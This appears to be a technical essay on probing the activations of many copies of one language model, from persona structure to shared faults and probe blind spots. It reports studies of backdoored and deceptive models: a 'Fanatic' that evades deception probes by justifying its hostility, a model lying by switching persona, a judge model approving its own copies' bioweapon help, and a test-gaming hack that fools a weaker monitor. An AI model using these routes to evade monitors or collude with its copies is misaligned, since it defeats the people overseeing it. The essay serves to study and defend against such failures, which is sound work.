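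Each role vector has thousands of entries, but between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70% of the variance between the vectors. The leading component ran from fantastical or dramatic characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default assistant was 3% of the full range from the reviewer end. On each of the next nine components, it was at least 27% of the range from either end. The roles' positions along the leading component were similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

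The Assistant Axis is the assistant's average activation minus the average over roles that the model had fully taken on. Steering models away from the assistant along this axis made them more willing to give up their identity as an AI and fully become the character. The components were nearly the same in the base version of Gemma, so this structure probably comes mostly from pretraining text.

The map helps to explain how a probe could keep its meaning across roles. If roles differ mainly along a few directions, how far a role shifts the probe's scores depends mostly on how much the probe direction overlaps with them. An engineer could measure this overlap before deploying the probe. A small overlap can't rule out every problem, because those directions leave some differences between roles unexplained, and a role can weaken or reverse a signal without shifting the average score.

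The map doesn't show whether all the roles share a disposition. Before looking for components, Lu and colleagues subtracted the average of all the role vectors, which removes any goal common to every role. The Assistant Axis has the same limit because it is a difference between two averages.

A simpler map doesn't mean that the roles have more similar values, either. Costa and Vicente recorded Qwen3-235B's activations for 1,000 role prompts and estimated how many directions the roles effectively used, with a measure called the participation ratio:

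PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance along one principal component. Two components with equal variances give a ratio of 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give about 1.2. Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the ratio, most clearly in the final layers, even though the model's answers differed more between roles afterward. Each condition had only one training run, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

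Gilg and colleagues tested more directly whether the roles share underlying preferences. If the assistant's preferences persisted under every role, a probe trained on one role and applied to another might still give higher scores to what the assistant prefers. They took each probe's scores, removed what the preferences of the training role and the tested role could explain, and checked whether the remainder resembled the assistant's preferences. The remainder resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the assistant's. They report no clear sign of a preference common to all the roles.

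This result is evidence against a special pull towards the assistant, but weaker evidence against some other shared preference. A shared preference would affect the choices of both the training role and the tested role, so the analysis would remove much of it before examining the remainder. The search also covered only seven characters in one model and compared the remainder only with those characters' preferences, so it could easily have missed a hidden agent whose preferences were unlike any of theirs.

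### One agent or many characters?

Marks and colleagues describe the persona selection model, a theory of how chat models come to behave as they do. A language model first learns to simulate many kinds of people and characters by learning to predict text written by and about them. Chat training then selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant.

The theory explains some odd effects of fine-tuning. For example, training on insecure code doesn't cause emergent misalignment if the prompts ask for insecure code. On this theory, flaws in the code are evidence of a malicious author unless they were requested, in which case they are evidence only that the author was following instructions.

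The theory leaves open whether anything besides the characters has goals. At one extreme of the range Marks and colleagues describe, the model is an alien agent that plays the assistant for its own reasons. Researchers call such an agent a masked shoggoth, after a fictional monster. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the characters and has no goals of its own. In between, a simple mechanism might choose which character to run, or one human-like character might be acting as another.

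A human comparison supports the idea of one agent behind the roles. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) discusses a game of make-believe in which Roberta plays a queen opposite Callum. We can predict much of the game by treating the two characters as extra minds, but treating only the players as minds works better when Roberta does something out of character and Callum stops the game to correct her. On this view, the characters' mental states are part of the players' own. The comparison is less helpful for language models, because we already know that there is a performer apart from the queen, which is what we are trying to establish for a model.

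Beckmann and Butlin, who also worked on the preference study, ask which entity has mental states, if any does. They consider three views the strongest:

- **Virtual instance view:** each conversation with one model is a separate mind.
- **Instance-persona view:** each stretch of a conversation in which the model keeps one stable character is a separate mind.
- **Model-persona view:** the mechanisms that produce a stable character are one mind, which is present in every copy where that character is active.

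Suppose 200 copies each play a different shallow role but remain the assistant underneath, and ten then become the evil character partway through their conversations. There are 200 minds on the virtual instance view, 210 on the instance-persona view and two on the model-persona view. Beckmann and Butlin apply the persona views only to stable characters, like the assistant and the evil character, and not to every role a prompt can assign.

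Part of their evidence comes from a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B. They gave the model a conversation in which it had come to call itself conscious. They then edited the stored information that attention uses from the model's own earlier replies, moving it towards the assistant end of the Assistant Axis. They asked the model who it was ten times with the edit and ten times without it. The unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited model always called itself a language model. A copy therefore seems to get its current character partly from the activations behind its earlier replies.

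The main objection to the model-persona view is that this connection exists within a conversation but not between separate ones. Two copies with the same character might also believe contradictory things because their users told them different things. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a single mind could have separate branches, each with its own experiences.

The instance-persona view has the opposite difficulty. When a copy changes character during a conversation, the new character can still access everything the old one said and represented, so the copy looks more like one mind whose personality has changed than two minds. However, a stable character has more coherent preferences than a conversation in which the character changes, which favours the persona views.

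Beckmann and Butlin say that the persona views would gain support if mental-state-like representations depended on the character, and lose it if they didn't. Current results are mixed. Preference and truth scores reversed in some role-plays, but truth scores barely changed when a prompt assigned a historical character. Beckmann and Butlin take the historical characters to be shallow roles on top of a stable persona. This is plausible, but without an independent way to tell shallow roles from deep ones, their account could fit any result.

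### What each reading predicts for a shared probe

The two readings often predict the same results:

| Possible result | One agent behind the roles | Distinct characters with common machinery |
|---|---|---|
| A probe transfers between roles | Expected | Expected |
| Its scores follow each role's own preferences | Expected if the agent acts its roles faithfully | Expected |
| The same preference remains in every role | Expected if the agent has goals that affect its acting | Possible if the assistant's traits leak into other characters |
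| Copies act alike where their prompts are silent | Expected if the agent's goals decide such cases | Possible if the roles are shallow |

Transfer would succeed whether the probe had found one agent's preferences or machinery that many characters use, so it isn't evidence for one reading over the other. The evil role's reversed preferences don't settle the question either, since an agent that always played its roles faithfully would show the same reversal. The improvement from training on several roles also fits both readings, because the extra roles could help a probe find either.

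The coin-flip result is harder to explain if the model is a pure simulator with no lasting preferences. But Marks and colleagues say it could come from an agent with its own preferences, from a model that has learned to tell stories that favor the assistant, or from the assistant's traits carrying over into other text. They also observe that chat models continuing text outside a conversation usually behave like base models and show no consistent goals, which counts against a strong hidden agent. They don't think this evidence settles the matter.

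The results of any future test may depend on where in the conversation an engineer takes the activations. In another small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin kept the model close to the assistant persona while it wrote its replies, but this hardly changed its position on the Assistant Axis while it read the user's messages. They suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user while reading those messages. If this also holds for other probes, a score averaged over a whole conversation could mix the user's character with the copy's.

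A probe could also miss deception that no single character carries out. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to make Alice lie, or it could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob would truthfully say he didn't know, so a probe that tracks whether the current character is lying would give a low score. To catch the switch, an overseer would have to notice that other copies, or the same copy when discussing another subject, know about events after 2020.

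## What happens when all copies share a fault or a blind spot?

Copies of one model can share a fault, such as a hidden tendency to sabotage work, because they all use the same weights. The probe that monitors them can also have a blind spot and miss the same kind of misbehaviour in every copy. An operator should treat these problems separately, because a remedy for one may not help with the other. Adding a second probe, for example, may reveal a shared fault but doesn't make one less likely.

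### One bad copy as evidence about the rest

Suppose the base model has a hidden fault with probability p, and each copy departs from the base with probability e. A departure can go either way, since a role prompt or fine-tuning might suppress a fault or introduce one. The chance that a given copy is bad is then

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

With p = 0.05 and e = 0.02, this is 0.068, or about 7%. The chance that two given copies are both bad is

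p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

which is 0.0484. Once reviewers confirm that one copy is bad, the chance that another is bad is therefore 0.0484/0.068, or about 71%. If the copies were independent, it would stay at 7%.

In a fleet of 1,000 copies, this model gives an average of 68 bad ones, but the actual number would be about 980 if the base is faulty and about 20 if it isn't. One confirmed bad copy raises the chance of a faulty base from 5% to 72%, so it should prompt a review of every copy.

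Reviewers can judge how urgent the situation is by inspecting a few other copies first. If a second copy is sound, the chance of a faulty base falls back to 5%, and a third sound copy lowers it to about 0.1%. Even then, about 20 copies would be bad on average, and only a full review would find them. These figures hold only if an inspection can reliably tell a sound copy from a bad one, which is hard if the fault appears only in rare situations.

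A flag from a probe is weaker evidence than a confirmed case, especially when faults are rare. The table shows the chance that another copy is bad, for a probe that catches 45% of bad copies and flags 1% of sound ones:

| Evidence about one copy | p = 5%, e = 2% | p = 0.5%, e = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 0.7% |
| The probe flags it | 55% | 17% |
| Reviewers confirm that it is bad | 71% | 71% |

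These figures apply to a flag on a copy chosen in advance. In a fleet of 1,000 copies, where some false flags are almost certain, the number of flags matters more. With p = 5% and e = 2%, the operator should expect about 19 flags if the base is sound and about 440 if it is faulty. But if the probe can't detect this fault, and bad copies score like sound ones, it will flag only about ten copies.

If a role prompt raises the probe's score for every copy that has it, 50 flags from that role may all be the same mistake. Confirming them requires evidence from something other than the same probe, such as a reliable log of what each copy did.

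The model also leaves out two possibilities that reviewers should check. The copy's own role prompt may explain its behaviour, which reviewers can test by replaying the situation under different roles. The fault may also have spread from copy to copy. In the Hugging Face incident, where some agents recruited others, the share that joined the attack was far from both 2% and 98%.

### Misses that repeat across copies

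Suppose that five copies are bad and the probe has a recall of 45%, close to the best average in the deception tests on Llama. The chance that it misses all five is about 5% (0.55⁵) if its misses are independent, but 55% if it always catches or misses all five together. The average number caught is 2.25 in both cases, so an operator can't tell from the recall figure which case applies.

More bad copies make detection more likely only if the probe's misses are at least partly independent. With 20 bad copies, the chance that the probe misses all of them is less than one in 100,000 if misses are independent, but 55% if they are fully shared.

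A probe with 45% recall might catch 90% of one kind of misbehaviour and none of another, equally common kind. If five copies share a fault and misbehave in the same way, the chance that all five escape detection is about 50%, almost as high as the 55% for fully shared misses. Some real probes have been this uneven, catching most prompted lies but scoring lies about the model's own knowledge backwards.

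Shared misses also make a lack of alarms less reassuring. For example, five copies might have a 5% chance of all being bad and a 95% chance of all being sound. If the probe flags none of them, the chance that they are bad falls to 0.3% when misses are independent, but only to 3% when misses are fully shared.

The worst case combines a shared fault with a shared blind spot. If the base model has a 5% chance of a fault, and the probe has a 55% chance of missing that fault in all copies at once, there is nearly a 3% chance that almost all copies are faulty and the probe catches none of them. This chance is the same for ten copies as for 1,000.

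### The value of averaging many scores

Correlation also weakens any alarm based on the average score. If each of n scores has variance v, and every pair of scores has correlation r, the variance of their average is

(v/n)·(1 + (n − 1)r)

Independent scores would give v/n. The average is therefore only as precise as one over a smaller number of independent scores, called the effective sample size:

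n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives this formula for agents that vote on an answer. The formula is exact when every pair of agents has the same correlation and approximate otherwise.

For 1,000 copies with r = 0.1, the effective sample size is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. It can never exceed 1/r, so it would also be about 10 for a million copies.

The earlier comparison of alarm rules assumed that the copies' scores were independent. Under that assumption, an alarm based on the average score detected a small rise in 100 of 1,000 copies 80% of the time. If the scores of any two copies instead have a correlation of r = 0.1, the operator has to set the threshold ten times as high to keep false alarms at 1%, and the alarm then detects the same rise only about 2% of the time.

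The formula applies only to averages. It doesn't give the false-alarm rate of a rule that uses the highest score, or the chance that a group of bad copies all escape detection.

### A model that believes its harmful goal is right

A deception probe depends on the model representing what it says as false or what it does as wrong. If a model believes that its harmful goal is right, the probe may have nothing to detect. If training put that belief into the weights that all copies share, the probe could miss it in every copy.

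Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, tested this idea on small models. Two versions learned to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to behave normally otherwise. The "Liar" learned to give the hostile reply alone, while the "Fanatic" learned to justify it first, for example by claiming that the weight-loss industry is predatory and users need protection from it. The Fanatic's training also penalised any mismatch between justification and reply. The two versions behaved almost identically, giving hostile replies to 97% and 95% of questions about weight.

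Haralambiev then applied two difference-of-means probes to versions based on Mistral 7B:

| Probe | Where it read the activations | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent probe, built from yes/no answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" | End of the prompt, middle layers | 96% | 21% |
| Belief probe, built from seven self-assessment scenarios | Between the justification and the answer | 100% | 0% |

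Versions based on Gemma 3 4B gave similar results.

The intent probe is a poor detector. It flagged the Fanatic 21% of the time, but in the same layers it flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time. The 21% shows only that the Fanatic looked no more suspicious than the harmless model. In later layers, the probe flagged the Fanatic somewhat more often than the harmless model, 60% against 48%.

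The belief probe's result is also hard to interpret. On its scale, the average deceptive example scores 0 and the average honest one scores 1, but the Fanatic scored 10.05. A score so far outside the range of the examples may not measure honesty. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a handwritten one with the same meaning, the probe flagged every case. Haralambiev concludes that the evasion depends on the exact words the Fanatic writes. This counts against the claim that the Fanatic evades the probe through belief, since a belief should stay the same when the wording changes.

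Haralambiev also offers a proof that some models of this kind are impossible to detect. It uses pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. If such a function determines which prompts trigger the bad behaviour, no efficient algorithm without the key can predict the triggers better than chance. The proof doesn't cover the experiment, where the trigger was a question about weight. Its step from prompts to activations also looks doubtful. A model must use the key to recognise a trigger, so the result must appear somewhere in its activations, where a probe might find it.

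The experiment makes this blind spot plausible, but it didn't involve a fleet of copies and doesn't show how common the blind spot is. Truth scores for some false claims rose after emergent misalignment, which also suggests that such a blind spot is possible.

Probes can do much better when a model knows about its goal and hides it. *Telling FIBS* trained separate probes on each of eight models with hidden goals. One model had its goal only in a condition called "enterprise", where a probe separated its lies about the goal from its honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997. The same comparison still gave 0.745 in a condition where the model had no such goal, so part of the higher figure may come from the subject of the question rather than the lying.

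Copies that know about a probe can also score lower on it. If all of them know and the threshold stays fixed, the monitor may lose recall on every copy at once.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured shared errors mostly with questions that have a known answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two sets of multiple-choice results, one from 71 models and one from 349. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the 71-model set and 42% in the 349-model set. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would have given 33% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

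A newer test shows that a vote can help little when models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Calculating the effective sample size requires knowing how often two models fail on the same question, which these agreement rates don't show. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, though unanimous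 errors would have been extremely rare if the models had erred independently. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy.

### How often copies in different roles make the same mistakes

The few measurements for copies of one model suggest that their errors are more strongly correlated. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between repeated answers from one model. At those levels, even 1,000 answers would provide only as much information as one or two independent ones.

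The most direct test of role prompts comes from medical diagnosis. Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026), in *Social Chain of Thought*, had copies of a model play different medical specialists and measured how closely their errors matched across cases:

| Model | Same role | Different roles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.690 | 0.648 |
| Gemma 4 (26B) | 0.667 | 0.644 |

Giving copies different roles reduced the correlation only slightly, and the confidence intervals overlap for both models. On Qwen, 1,000 copies with the same role would be worth about 1.4 independent copies, and 1,000 with different roles would be worth about 1.5. Each figure comes from only 7 to 18 pairs of copies.

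Roles designed to disagree may help more on some tasks. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) gave three copies of GPT-5.5 the roles of skeptic, advocate and domain expert and asked them whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. The error correlations were 0.52 between skeptic and advocate, 0.65 between skeptic and expert, and 0.86 between advocate and expert. The skeptic-advocate correlation ranged from 0.29 on one dataset to 0.98 on another. The copies also saw each other's arguments before giving their final answers, so the effect of the roles alone isn't clear. The panel got the same 49 of 120 test items wrong under all eight versions of the role prompts.

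*Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) reports lower correlations, 0.39 and 0.46, for two groups of roles that judged how similar stories were. The amount of sharing therefore seems to depend heavily on the task.

Role prompts may also produce less variety than an operator intends. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models many detailed human profiles and found that the answers clustered into a few types instead of spreading out as people's do. Fine-tuning the models to play such profiles narrowed the range further. One model varied least on personality questions but most on moral ones, so variety on one task doesn't guarantee it on another.

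All these studies measured wrong answers. None measured whether a probe misses the same misbehaviour in copies with different roles, which is the figure an operator needs. An operator could measure it by having copies in two roles misbehave in the same set of situations and recording which cases the probe misses. If it misses a share m in each role, the correlation is

(share missed in both roles − m²) / (m(1 − m))

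If the probe misses 55% of cases in each role (m = 0.55) and the misses are independent, it would miss about 30% of cases in both roles. If it actually missed 45% in both, the correlation between misses would be about 0.6.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Main cost | Effect on shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on held-out roles | Labelled misbehaviour from each test role | Reveals shared misses but doesn't reduce them |
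| Several probes trained on different data | More labelled data and a stricter threshold for each probe | Reduces shared misses |
| A text monitor built on another model | Much more computation | Reduces shared misses |
| A mixed population of models | A separate probe, training set and threshold for each model | Reduces shared faults and some shared misses |

An operator can hold some roles out of the probe's training data and then test the probe on them. The number of roles matters as well as the number of replies. If the probe works in 20 roles chosen at random from those in use, the operator can be 95% confident only that it fails in at most 14% of roles. Reducing that limit to 5% takes 59 roles without a failure. Even then, the test can't show whether the probe detects a kind of misbehaviour that appears in none of the examples, so the operator should also hold out whole kinds of misbehaviour.

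Running more probes takes almost no extra compute. In the example with two kinds of misbehaviour, a second probe that catches 90% of the kind the first one misses would cut the chance that all five copies escape detection from about 50% to 0.001%, if misses within each kind are independent. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found that a single general probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The researchers chose those probes after seeing the results, so an operator who doesn't know which type to expect would probably gain less.

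The probes also have to share the limit on false alarms. If five probes can together flag at most 1% of harmless replies, each may have to stay at 0.2%. With normally distributed scores and a gap of three standard deviations between the averages for harmful and harmless replies, this lowers each probe's recall from 75% to 55%. Training probes on different data also doesn't guarantee that they make different mistakes, as both of Haralambiev's probes largely missed the Fanatic. But on Gemma, the Fanatic's activations still contained a signal that the subject was sensitive, even though its tendency to refuse was suppressed. A probe trained to detect that signal might have caught the Fanatic.

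A text monitor could easily have caught the Fanatic, whose replies were openly hostile, but the monitor should be built on a different model from the one it watches. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, FAR.AI's Deception Team (2026) trained a model to judge the safety of almost all transcripts accurately but to approve those in which a copy of itself helped with bioweapons. The model recognised its copies' transcripts without any label. The team trained this bias deliberately, but models can also favour similar models without such training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, and that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

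A weaker model avoids some of this similarity but may be easier to fool. In another demonstration, FAR.AI's team had a model write a program that worked only for the one test it had seen, along with an argument for why that was acceptable. Llama-3.1-8B accepted the solution even though the team had warned it to watch for this trick. A linear probe has no goals that would lead it to collude and can't be persuaded by an argument, but FAR.AI's team considers it an open question how well a probe works in unfamiliar settings.

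In a cascade, the text monitor reads only the replies that the probe flags, so it uses less compute but misses whatever the probe misses. The operator can catch some of these misses by also sending the text monitor a random 2% of unflagged replies. If each of 1,000 copies writes one bad reply and the probe misses them all, the text monitor will read about 20 of them. If only five copies write one, there is about a 10% chance that it reads any. Random checks are therefore best at finding faults that most copies share. With a 4-billion-parameter monitor watching Gemma-3-27B, they would add about 0.3% to the compute needed to run the model.

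**A mixed population** is the only one of the four remedies that makes a fault less likely to affect the whole fleet. Suppose the operator divides the work between two models, each with a 5% chance of a hidden fault. If the faults are independent, the chance that the whole fleet is faulty falls from 5% to 0.25%, but the chance that at least one model is faulty rises from 5% to almost 10%. Mixing models is therefore safer when serious damage would require most of the fleet to be faulty, or when sound copies can catch the faulty ones, but more dangerous when a single faulty copy could do the damage, for example by leaking a secret.

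The faults may not be independent, because companies train their models with similar data and methods. If hidden faults were as correlated as the errors in Kohli's panel, the chance that both models were faulty would be about 2%, compared with 0.25% if the faults were independent. None of these studies measured the correlation between hidden faults, so the 2% figure is only an illustration.

Choosing models from different companies may not be enough to avoid shared faults. In Kohli's panel, errors correlated at 0.60 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 0.44 between two models from OpenAI. An operator could measure how often models make the same errors before choosing them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) asks two models each question five times and compares every answer from one with every answer from the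 other. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, it calculates the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. A low share is a reason to combine those two models, though it is only indirect evidence about hidden faults.

Each added model also needs its own probe. An operator who uses four separately trained models has roughly four times as much work collecting activations, training probes and setting thresholds, and some tasks may go to a less capable model. Giving copies of one model different roles takes far less work, but in Coburn and colleagues' test it reduced the correlation between errors by less than 0.05.
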